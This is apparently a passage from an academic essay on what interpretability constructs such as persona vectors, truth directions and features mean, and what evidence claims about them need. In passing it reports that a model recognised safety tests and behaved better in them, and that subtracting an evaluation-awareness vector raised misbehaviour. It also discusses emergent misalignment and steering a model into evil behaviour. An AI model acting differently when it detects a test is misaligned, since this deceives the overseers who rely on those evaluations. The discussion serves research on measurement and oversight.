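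*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish two explanations. Harmful training might move the Assistant towards a worse character (persona selection), or it might damage the model's ability to keep characters apart and play them consistently (collapse). The test would train a model on harmful data while forcing it to answer questionnaires as before when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still turned bad while the other characters stayed intact, that would support persona selection. If the Assistant no longer turned bad, collapse would look more likely.

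The most serious evidence against a complete version of the account would be a goal that persisted across all the model's characters and outside conversations. Marks and colleagues report that models usually show no such goals when they continue text outside a conversation, but they consider the evidence far from settled.

### Do persona vectors stay the same?

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness while a model played various characters, and found that the vectors depended materially on the character. If a persona vector corresponded to a stable part of the model, it should have been much the same for each character. The differences were consistent across traits and were associated with differences in how well the vectors steered and how well probes worked. The usual vector for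 assertiveness may therefore be a vector for assertiveness in the Assistant, and a monitor that relies on it could work less well when the model stops acting as the Assistant.

All the characters may still share a scale for valuing tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, and found a preference vector that kept tracking the model's choices when different prompts changed what it preferred. A persona could then consist partly in which tasks get a high value on that scale.

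Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points in the original training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose intermediate versions are public. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of training, though humour barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished assistant towards the trait. This supports the claim that later training draws on characters the model already has.

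It also makes it harder to say when two vectors are the same persona. The early and late vectors have the same effect on behaviour but point in quite different directions. They are still much closer than chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Other ways of eliciting the traits also gave vectors that steered well, but each brought out a different side of the persona. "The evil vector", like "the truthfulness direction", seems to name a family of vectors rather than a single one.

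The audit by Zeng and colleagues covers 53 traits in two models. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering adds at most 10 points, and steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. They call a trait intractable if neither steering nor the extraction procedure gives a usable result. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and 1 intractable one. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the counts were 29, 18 and 6, counting "evil". Natural traits tended to be those that training encourages. Six of the 17 traits about a therapist's manner were natural in both models, and a psychologist who had not seen the results had marked all six as desirable.

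A trait that comes naturally to a model can have a direction even if steering toward it barely raises its score, because the score is already near the top of the scale. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, steering toward "dependable" could not meaningfully raise a score of 93.5, but steering away from it lowered the score to 68.9.

Evil was intractable in gpt-oss-20b for a different reason. The procedure finds a direction through answers the model writes in character, and this model refused to write evil ones, so there was nothing to average. When Zeng and colleagues took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original, the original produced evil behaviour, with some refusals remaining in its written reasoning. The model therefore had a usable direction that the procedure had missed. This counts against strict operationalism, which implies that "the evil vector"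 has no meaning for this model.

### Personality tests for language models

Persona vectors would be more informative if they agreed with measurements that did not come from the same description. Psychologists measure the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with questionnaires, and links to those scores could form part of a nomological network for personas. Feng and colleagues steered models along vectors for both ends of each trait and gave them an adapted 44-item questionnaire. For most traits, the score rose almost in proportion to steering strength, with correlations above 0.9. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness.

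This shows that the vectors affect more than answers to the questions used to make them. Feng and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire as scenarios because models' descriptions of themselves often don't match their behaviour. But the two measurements are not fully independent, because GPT-4.1-mini scored both the persona answers and the scenario answers. If it scores extraversion in an odd way, that alone could produce much of the agreement.

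Other researchers doubt that the questionnaires measure personality in models at all. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, object that small changes of wording can shift a model's scores considerably even when the model is unchanged, and that a questionnaire records a role the model is performing, which may not be the model's own disposition.

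Their alternative uses activations. They prompt a model to show a trait and to avoid it, and have a judge score both sets of answers, which gives $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$. They then measure how far along the persona vector the model lies under a neutral prompt, as a fraction $k$ of the distance between the two extremes. The trait score is

$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{neg}} + k\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}}).$$

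These scores changed less when Ma and colleagues reworded the questions, but a stable score can still be wrong, and this one still depends on how well the model acts. If one model scores 90 when told to be neurotic, another that plays the part less convincingly scores 40, and both score 10 when told to be calm, then the points halfway along their vectors correspond to scores of 50 and 25. Those midpoints differ only because one model performs neuroticism more convincingly than the other.

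The objection about performance also depends on the model having a disposition underneath its roles. If Marks and colleagues are right, the default Assistant is itself a role, and a questionnaire given to it measures the character that users will meet. That may be all a company needs to predict how its product will behave. This reply doesn't answer the complaint about wording, since even a fictional character should not become more anxious because someone rephrased the question. A test that works well for people may also relate differently to the trait it measures when given to a model, which is a problem of measurement invariance.

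### A thing or a description

"Extraversion" may be only a convenient summary of what someone does, and "the Assistant" could be a summary too. The question matters more if a persona might be a mind. *Where is the Mind?*, by Beckmann and Butlin, asks which parts of an AI system, if any, we should count as one mind. They think there are three serious candidates. One is the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the other two involve personas, either within one conversation or across everything a model does. A persona would be an odd thing to count as a mind if it were only a label for a style of text. They take the persona-based candidates seriously because researchers can now find internal structures behind characters that are coherent and recur.

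How much structure a persona needs depends on what it takes to have beliefs and desires. An interpretationist holds that something has them if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. On that view, a good description of the Assistant's goals is enough for it to have them, and the evil vector need not correspond to anything simple inside the model. A representationalist also requires internal states that play the roles of beliefs and desires. The evidence on persona vectors only partly supports the existence of such states. Some directions affect a wide range of behaviour, and some exist before the training that makes them easy to notice. But they change with the character being played, they mix several features, and latents associated with the Assistant stay active while the model is pretending to be someone else. Because of those shared latents, a representationalist might count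 the Assistant and the character it is playing as one persona, whereas an interpretationist can count two.

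## Whether any meaning is left without explanation and prediction

Suppose a researcher computes a truth direction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saves it and then loses her notes. The file contains 4,096 numbers and no label. A colleague who opens it can work out the vector's length, or its angle to some other vector, but he can't tell from the numbers that they have anything to do with truth. This suggests an argument that a construct means nothing beyond what researchers explain and predict with it:

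1. The procedure that defines a construct yields only a mathematical object, such as a vector, a subspace or a classifier.
2. A mathematical object is not about anything by itself.
3. What connects the object to a concept such as truth is its role in explaining and predicting what a network does.
4. So without that role, no meaning remains.

Few people would dispute the first premise for a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels. It is less clear for probes, which learn from labels, and for persona vectors, which start from a written description of a trait. Where a vector came from may help determine what it is about, just as a photograph shows one identical twin and not the other because only one of them stood in front of the camera. The origin of the vector in the file connects it to a particular set of statements, but doesn't settle whether it is about truth or common belief, because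 in a collection like Marks and Tegmark's the true statements are also commonly believed.

The claim that the object isn't about anything is harder to assess, because a direction in a running network, unlike a list in a file, has effects whether or not anyone has a theory about it, as in the three-number network. But something can have effects without having a meaning. Pressing a brake pedal slows a car, but the pedal isn't about slowness. Changing a network's activations enough along most directions would affect its output, yet few people would say that most directions mean something.

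The argument also confuses the meaning of a phrase with the content of an internal structure. Without researchers, the phrase "the truthfulness direction" would not exist, but the structure still could, just as dinosaurs had hearts before anyone had the word "heart". It is harder to say whether the structure could have content without researchers. That would require something other than their explanations to connect the structure to truth.

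### What training selected

One possible source of meaning is the network's own history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers extended this idea to representation, in a family of theories called teleosemantics. Roughly, an internal state represents a condition if the state's function is to guide behaviour that suits that condition. Nicholas Shea has developed a version in which functions can come from learning as well as evolution. This suits neural networks, because training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors.

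The toy model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has a history of this kind, since separating true from false statements helped it predict later tokens. If such a history is enough to give a structure content, then the network's use of the structure connects it to truth, even if no researcher explains or predicts anything with it.

However, the same history can fit several contents. A frog snaps at flies, which are food for frogs and also small, dark, moving things. Evolution favoured frogs whose internal state matched all of these, so it is hard to say which one the state represents. The same problem arises for a truth direction. Friedman and Duede suggest that "reasonableness" and "being widely believed by experts" may closely match truth in a researcher's data, and these properties could also match it in the training text.

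Sometimes the training history does favour one candidate. Suppose a direction could help a network predict what the author will assert in each of 1,000 training passages. In 980 of them, the author asserts something both true and popular. In 15 the author repeats a popular misconception, and in 5 the author corrects one. A direction that tracked truth would have helped 985 times, one that tracked popular belief 995 times, and one that tracked what the author was about to assert all 1,000 times. If a direction's content is whatever made it most helpful, this history counts against truth. It therefore weakens the hope that training on text produces a representation of truth, though later training that rewards correct answers could change the balance. For other candidates, the history might not favour either one. "What this author will assert" and "what a typical author of the preceding sentence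 would assert" might agree in all 1,000 passages, which would leave no basis in the history for choosing between them.

Williams and colleagues mention another family of theories, in which a structure represents something by matching its organisation, as a map matches the layout of a city. Such a match depends on neither researchers nor a history. The seven positions on the weekday circle are in calendar order, so the circle matches the week. But it also matches the seven notes of a major scale, which start again after the seventh, and any other cycle of seven things. The match therefore narrows down what the circle could represent, but not to one thing.

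### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that even Shea's account gives states a determinate content only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. Her own view, set out in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, is realist about vehicles and pragmatist about content, meaning that the internal structures are real but what they represent depends partly on what the theorist is trying to do.

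Egan distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. The small network that does modular addition shows the difference, because it computes the same function whatever its numbers stand for. If $p$ is 12, one person could use it to add hours on a clock and another to add semitones on a keyboard. Saying that the network adds hours is what she calls a gloss. In her *Brains Blog* precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that the purpose of a gloss is to let people assess internal states for accuracy. If the network answers 3 when someone adds 5 hours to 9 o'clock, the user can say it got the time wrong. In her view, states have meaning and accuracy conditions only relative to such a gloss.

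Egan would therefore agree that researchers supply the content, but she holds that content isn't strictly necessary for explanation in cognitive science and serves only heuristic purposes. The function the network computes and the structures that compute it explain its answers. If the researchers disappeared, the gloss would disappear too, but those structures would still compute that function. Much more would be left than in the file with 4,096 unlabelled numbers.

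Critics doubt that this position is stable. *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* places it close to eliminativism, the view that mental content isn't real, except that pragmatists keep talking about content because it is useful. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts the distinction between mathematical and cognitive content but thinks Egan dismisses cognitive content too quickly, because the relation between the two shows how a perceiver is connected to its surroundings. Mace and Roskies call realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". They may fit together uneasily because researchers usually find a vehicle through its content. Engels and colleagues recognised the weekday circle because its latents were active on the names of days, and without that clue the plane would have been one of infinitely many. But how researchers find a structure need not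 determine what it is.

The modular-addition network also makes Egan's view look more plausible than it may be for language models. Its inputs are bare numbers, whereas a language model's inputs are words that people already use to talk about things. Someone who interpreted the weekday circle as a representation of musical notes would have to ignore that it responds to "Thursday". Egan could reply that interpreting the word is itself part of the gloss. But the people who wrote the training text had already settled what "Thursday" means, so an interpretability researcher isn't free to choose. She has more freedom to choose between truth and common belief as interpretations, because the same sentences can be evidence for either.

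### Naming an unknown cause

A phrase can also refer to something that nobody can yet explain. In 1888, Londoners began to use the name Jack the Ripper for whoever had committed a series of murders, though they knew almost nothing about him. The philosopher Saul Kripke used this example to show how a description can fix what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning.

A researcher could introduce "the evil persona" in the same way, as a name for whatever in a fine-tuned model causes its bad financial advice. She would have to assume that something in the model causes the advice, which is already a small piece of explanation. But the phrase would then refer to that cause even if everything else she believed about it were wrong, so its meaning would not depend on a successful explanation.

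This works only if there is a suitable cause. If two men had committed the murders independently, "Jack the Ripper" would not have named either of them. Wang and colleagues found several latents that contributed to different kinds of misbehaviour in their fine-tuned model, so "whatever causes it" may not refer to a single thing. A chain of causes is also a problem. The user's question changes some early activations, which change later ones, which change the answer, and each of these is a cause. The researcher has to specify which kind of cause she means, perhaps one that operates across many topics and that fine-tuning strengthened. Each addition makes her description more like a theory, so the phrase depends more on that theory being roughly right.

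### Three imaginary systems

Thought experiments can show where accounts that agree about ordinary networks differ. In the first, a company trains a language model, stores it and goes bankrupt before anyone examines it.

In the second, a faulty disk fills with random bits that happen to match the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exactly. This is possible, but with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance is one in $2^{128\text{ billion}}$. Unlike these random bits, an ordinary copy shares the trained model's history because it is made from that model.

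The third system is a table that lists the model's next-token probabilities for every prompt of 100 tokens. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the table needs about $10^{511}$ entries. It gives the same outputs as the model but has no layers or activations. The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence.

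Suppose that the original model has a direction that separates true statements from false ones and that its later layers use. Here is what each account implies about the three systems:

| Account | Trained but never examined | Chance duplicate | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalist: the term means a procedure | The procedure would return a vector, but nobody has run it | The procedure returns the same vector as for the original | Nobody can run the procedure |
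| Role in a theory | It has the direction if something fills the role | Same as the original | Nothing can fill a role that involves activations |
| Causal realist | It has the direction, and facts in the world helped to shape it | It has the direction, but facts in the world had no part in shaping it | No direction |
| Pragmatist | The term serves nobody's aims here | The term is as useful as for the original | Only terms for behaviour are useful |
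| Teleosemantics | The direction represents whatever training selected it to track | The direction represents nothing, at least at first | No direction to have a content |
| Egan | A real vehicle, without content until someone supplies a gloss | Same, once someone examines it | No vehicle of this kind |

In the unexamined model, later layers would use the direction whenever the model ran, so a researcher who studied it could add only a description. Egan might say that the direction already has a content relative to any gloss someone could supply. Since people could supply many glosses, it would have many contents, and the choice between them would still depend on somebody's purposes.

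The duplicate is a harder case for teleosemantics, which implies that its direction represents nothing, even though every probe, ablation and steering experiment would give the same result as on the original. Defenders usually accept this consequence. They can reply that a heart assembled by chance would have no function either, however well it pumped. An account like Shea's can also make the consequence less severe, because it lets functions arise from what keeps a system in existence. If a company used the duplicate and kept it because its answers were accurate, the direction would begin to acquire a history that could give it a function.

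An engineer could permanently add a steering vector to a model's weights, giving the model a structure that no training had selected. The structure's function, if it had one, would come from the engineer's intention. Researchers predicting what the altered model will do next can ignore whether training or an engineer produced the structure. They need its history only to explain why it is there. It is therefore doubtful that a structure needs a training history to have the kind of content interpretability researchers care about, although such a history is good evidence about what a structure tracks.

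A causal realist's judgment of the duplicate depends on what "truthfulness" refers to. If it refers to an internal structure that affects the probe's score, the duplicate has it. If it refers to truth in the world, the score matches the truth only by coincidence, because no fact about Paris influenced the duplicate's weights.

A lookup table that reproduces a model's outputs has no features and no activations for a probe to read. It still has any persona that is only a pattern in outputs. If the model would flatter a user with a risky financial plan, the table returns the same flattery. Anyone who thinks a persona disappears when a table replaces the model must mean more by "persona" than behaviour.

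### Real parts or useful results

Interpretability researchers also disagree about whether their explanations have to describe real things. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that explanations must do this at least in mechanistic interpretability, the search for the causal mechanisms inside networks. They require explanations to be "ontic", meaning that they consist of real entities, and contrast these with explanations that make something easier to understand or predict but may rely on idealisations. For example, some researchers have explained why networks come to use one circuit over another by saying that the circuit they use is more efficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify this explanation as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency.

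They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. The giant lookup table is perfectly behaviourally faithful to the model it copies, but not at all explanatorily faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation still depends on the concepts a person starts with and on her aims. Someone who wants to make crude changes to a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. This is consistent with their demand for real entities, because different explanations of the same model can both be accurate.

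It is less clear what makes a direction a real entity, since any list of 4,096 numbers defines one. Requiring the steps to match helps, but researchers may still disagree about which steps a network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that two groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. If there is a real mechanism, at least one group was wrong, but we still need a way to decide which. Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for qualities that tend to indicate truth, such as simplicity, success on new data and usefulness in later tasks. In their view, if a truthfulness direction helps to catch lies, that is evidence that it is real, but not what makes it real.

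In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) rely much more heavily on usefulness. They describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and began to judge its work by proxy tasks, which have measurable results that should indicate progress towards a larger goal, in their case making advanced AI safe. A proxy is good if success on it would make researchers more confident that they were getting closer to that goal.

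Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but it had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This made the tests more informative, even though the researchers had no complete account of how the model recognises a test.

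Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given sparsity. These scores improved, but the team could not say what a lower error meant, or how low the error had to be. They learned more by testing the prediction that probes built from a few interpretable latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

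Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on structure that also matters outside the task. Two explanations of a model's internals can both account for success on the proxy but predict different results on the real goal. Researchers can't draw a conclusion about the goal without evidence that rules out the explanation that would fail there. Nanda and colleagues treat the weakness of probes on unfamiliar data as a reason to test methods on practical tasks early, but Joshi and colleagues cite the same weakness as a sign that the training data had not determined which features should carry over.

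The objection matters in the test of Claude, where subtracting the vector raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0 to 8 per cent. If the subtraction only stopped the model from noticing that it was in a test, 8 per cent is an estimate of how often it would misbehave when it believed the situation was real. If the subtraction also made the model more willing to misbehave in general, the estimate is too high. The rise fits both explanations, so researchers need to know something about what the vector does before they can use the result, and they can't learn that from the name "evaluation-awareness vector".

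A pragmatist can answer that this calls for more tests, such as subtracting other vectors of the same size to see whether misbehaviour rises as much. Researchers would then be using results to rule out the rival explanation, so the two sides may end up doing similar experiments in practice. They differ most about cases that nobody can test in advance, such as a future model that has a reason to deceive its developers. In those cases, past success is reassuring only if there is some reason to expect it to continue.

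Joshi and colleagues, however, do not share Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement. They describe identifiability as concerning what researchers can reliably recover, not which entities exist. They also say a latent's meaning is fixed if the latent is the same, apart from order and scale, in every solution that fits the data equally well. That would settle which structure a researcher is naming, but not always what the structure represents. For example, if truth and common belief never vary separately in the data, it would not settle which of the two a latent represents.

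### Real patterns

Dennett (1991) takes a position between useful fictions and real parts in *Real Patterns*, where he compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could cut out of an object. Dennett defines another point just as precisely, the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. That point is useless, whereas a centre of gravity is useful in science because it helps to represent real forces. Similarly, a random direction in activation space is as well defined as a truthfulness direction.

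To say when a pattern is real, Dennett imagines sending someone a picture of 900 black or white dots. Sending the colour of each dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with some errors, it is shorter to send "bars" and list the errors. Suppose that each dot has a probability $p$ of being wrong. Leaving aside the few bits needed to describe the bars, the shortest message then has an average length of about

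$$900\,\big[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big] \text{ bits}.$$

Once the bars in one of Dennett's 900-dot pictures have been described, specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1 per cent are wrong, 422 bits if 10 per cent are, and 730 bits if 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent it takes 900 bits, as many as listing every dot, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of it. One of his pictures came from the same program as the others but has so much noise that the bars have disappeared, so it lacks the pattern despite its origin. A chance duplicate of a picture with visible bars does have the pattern, even though the program didn't produce it.

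His definition implies that a construct depends on prediction being possible, but not on people making predictions. The patterns would remain even if nobody explained or predicted anything, because the shorter descriptions would still exist in the mathematical sense, but there would be no patterns if nothing could be predicted. For example, a direction whose projection carried no information about the truth of any statement, and had no effect on any answer, would not be a truthfulness direction on any of these accounts, except perhaps the strictest operationalism.

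More than one pattern can pass Dennett's test, though. Suppose a direction gives each of 1,000 statements a high or low reading, and the readings match truth 90 per cent of the time and common belief 94 per cent. Someone who already knows which statements are true needs about 469 bits to record the readings, and someone who knows which ones people believe needs about 327. Both figures are below the 1,000 bits needed to list the readings one by one, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. Common belief is the better label for these statements because it gives the shorter description. The length of the description depends on what the observer already knows. Dennett accepts this dependence on the observer, and gives the example of chess experts, who see a real position as a pattern where a beginner sees scattered pieces.

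Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply Dennett's idea to language models. They hold that grammatical structures are real patterns in the behaviour of both people and models, and that such a structure can explain behaviour even if it doesn't correspond neatly to any one mechanism. Nefdt and Ladyman object that this reverses one of Dennett's favourite examples, the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for switching squares on and off produce complicated moving shapes. In language, the theory is supposed to be simple and the mechanism underneath it messy. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to that belief, but saying that they believe it still helps to predict what they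 will say.

This answer works better for some constructs than for others. A model's agreement with its users can be a real pattern whatever causes it, but the claim that the model has a direction for agreeing with them is about a mechanism, so it depends on the cause. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which measures how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern, and counts the pattern as well instantiated if a short program can do the interpreting. A short program can turn a position on the weekday circle into the name of a day. The lookup table stores only final answers, so a program would presumably have to redo the model's computation to find the same intermediate step there, and the structure would then come from the program rather than the table.

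### Features, probes and personas without their users

Of the three, features keep the most meaning without explanation and prediction. Even if no one studied Mistral 7B, its later layers would still use the plane containing the weekday circle to determine which day a prompt mentions. How the network uses the plane, together with the words that activate it, nearly determines what the plane represents. For a supposed truth feature, the same kinds of facts may not settle whether it represents truth, common belief or likely assertion, in which case its name is partly an interpretation. Even less meaning may remain for an individual latent that appears with one random seed and not with others. Without the researcher's decision to train that particular autoencoder, there may be only a subspace that many dictionaries divide in different ways.

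The subtraction argument comes closest to succeeding with probes. The network's training did not select the probe, which was trained separately, and the researcher supplied both the labels and the purpose of matching them. A thermometer in a world without people would still expand and contract with the temperature, although its scale would no longer mean anything. In the same way, the probe's output would still vary with the activations, and a linear classifier could still separate these statements at this layer. But the probe would not be a "lie detector", because that name depends on what somebody uses it to detect.

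What remains of a persona depends on which of its senses is in question. As a pattern in behaviour, a persona needs neither observers nor a particular mechanism, so even the lookup table can have one. Part of what such a pattern contributes is measurable. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation $E$ accounts for several observations together than one at a time:

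$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose 10 per cent of a company's fine-tuned models give harmful medical advice and 10 per cent give harmful legal advice. If one persona accounts for both behaviours, the same models show both, and the probability that a model does so is 0.1. If the behaviours were independent, it would be 0.01. The first probability is ten times the second, so the persona's co-explanation for a model that shows both is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A researcher who stopped believing in the persona would lose the ability to predict one kind of harm from the other, but the two would still occur together.

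A persona defined as a direction depends on people more than a feature does, because the vector for "evil" reflects a researcher's description of evil and a judge's reading of it. If a persona is instead defined as a cause of behavior, it depends on people no more than a feature does, since whatever makes the harmful models harmful would do so even if nobody had named it. That cause might turn out to be several things that no single name fits.

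## What evidence a claim about a construct needs

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model that distinguishes its harmful answers from its harmless ones. She might claim only that the direction predicts harmful answers. She might also claim that pushing the model along the direction causes harmful answers, or that the direction caused one particular harmful answer. Each claim needs different evidence, even if all three concern the same model and the same kind of text she used to find the direction.

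### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a construct into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about single cases. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

An association is a relation that researchers can observe without changing anything. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a linear probe on layer 12 predicts the sentiment of new texts with 92 per cent accuracy, so knowing the activation $h$ changes the probability of the label $y$: $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. This supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses it. Amnesic probing has shown that a model may make little use of a property that a probe can decode accurately.

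A claim that an activation affects a model's output needs evidence from an intervention. Suppose a researcher adds a sentiment direction at layer 12 while the model continues 100 film reviews, and the number of positive continuations rises from 50 to 70. She is comparing $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where $y$ is the sentiment of the continuation and $do(h := \tilde h)$ means that she set the activation $h$ to $\tilde h$. She can claim that adding the direction makes continuations more positive on reviews like these, but she can't yet claim that the direction is the model's sentiment mechanism, because other directions might have the same effect and the model might not rely on this one when nobody intervenes.

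The average also doesn't show what the push did to any particular review. The same average could result if 20 negative continuations became positive and nothing else changed, or if 35 became positive and 15 positive ones became negative. Of the 50 reviews the model had continued negatively, the push changed 40 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second. A counterfactual claim is about one of these reviews, for example that the model would have continued it positively if the researcher had added the direction, and evidence for that claim doesn't support any claim about the other 99.

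Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network's computation is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed. The researcher can therefore test a counterfactual about the push by rerunning the same review with the push and keeping any random choice of words the same. But people usually want to know a different counterfactual, such as whether the model would have recommended the film if it had taken the review to be positive. To answer that, she has to know what the activations would have been in that case and what else would have stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues say this requires a model of how the variables depend on one another, which patching does not supply. They think most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

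Even "70 out of 100" needs some care. Asiaee points out that an average effect is an average over some collection of inputs and some set of interventions, so changing either one changes the claim. The average also has a margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent tests, a simple interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on either side, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With 100 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$ that is 0.136, so the true rate could be anywhere from 56 to 84 per cent. This holds only if the researcher decided on 100 reviews beforehand. If she kept checking and stopped when the result looked good, the simplest interval that allows for this runs from 44 to 96 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent she started from. A less conservative method reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

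### An effect without a mechanism

An intervention can have a large, well-measured effect and still mislead researchers about what the altered part normally does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song immediately gets worse, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream of that region.

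Lamsiyah and colleagues explain a related problem with activation patching that Makelov and colleagues found. A direction can combine two parts, one that varies with a concept but has no effect on the output, and another that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

Imagine a network in which positive reviews have the activation $(1, 0, 1)$ and negative ones $(-1, 0, -1)$. Its later layers ignore the first number and compute a sentiment score, which is twice the second number plus the third. Positive reviews therefore score 1 and negative ones −1. The second number is 0 on all ordinary text. Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. If a researcher gives a negative review the component along $v$ that a positive review has, its activation becomes

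$$(-1, 0, -1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, -1),$$

and its score becomes $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, exactly that of a positive review. The direction also works as a probe, since positive and negative reviews project to 0.71 and −0.71. Ablating it gives both kinds a score of 0, so the network can no longer tell them apart.

The direction $v$ passes tests of reading, steering and dependence like those in the earlier theory of a truthfulness direction. But sentiment normally affects the output only through the third number, while each edit worked by changing the second number, which never changes on ordinary text. The researcher could discover this by repeating the patch with the second number held at 0, since the score would then stay at −1.

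Her original conclusion depended on the assumption that the patch did not activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Statisticians call this an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out her explanation.

### How papers word their claims

Economists routinely state their identification assumptions when they make causal claims. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. They also want researchers to say what result would count against each assumption and how their conclusions would change if it failed. In May 2026, they audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions informally. Five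 treated a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to follow.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. They also report finding no section on assumptions in a further 30 papers, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

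Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. Under human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims and rated the level of evidence that each method could provide and the level that the wording suggested. "Is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual, the highest level. For 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording could be read as stronger than the evidence. The gap was two levels in 12.4 per cent, as when someone trains a probe and reports that the model "encodes" a property.

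The figure of about half is rough. It fell to 47.0 per cent when Joshi and colleagues excused claims that seemed too strong only because of conventional phrasing, and to 41.9 per cent when the same model repeated the ratings through an automated procedure. Seven language models rated every claim. On a scale like the one above, their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, and the wording score was below the minimum of 0.6 set in advance. Their agreement on how confident they were in the ratings was only 0.11. Claude had been less confident about the claims with larger gaps, but because the models' confidence ratings agreed so little, this is weak evidence that those claims were harder to judge.

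The figure also depends on a debatable decision about "encodes". Someone who writes that a layer encodes sentiment may mean that later layers use the information there, which is a claim about interventions and not about a single review. On that reading, many of the one-level gaps would disappear. Joshi and colleagues also counted "may encode" as "encodes", because they were measuring how readers could take the wording. They say the figure should not be used as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

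### Two constructs or one construct with two names

The seven language models learned from overlapping text that included interpretability papers, so they may have agreed because they interpret text in similar ways. Psychologists similarly worry that two questionnaires may give matching results only because some people answer "yes" to everything.

As a remedy, Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* proposed that researchers measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods. The evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring one construct agree, and discriminant when measures of different constructs agree much less. Discriminant evidence is most persuasive when those measures use the same method.

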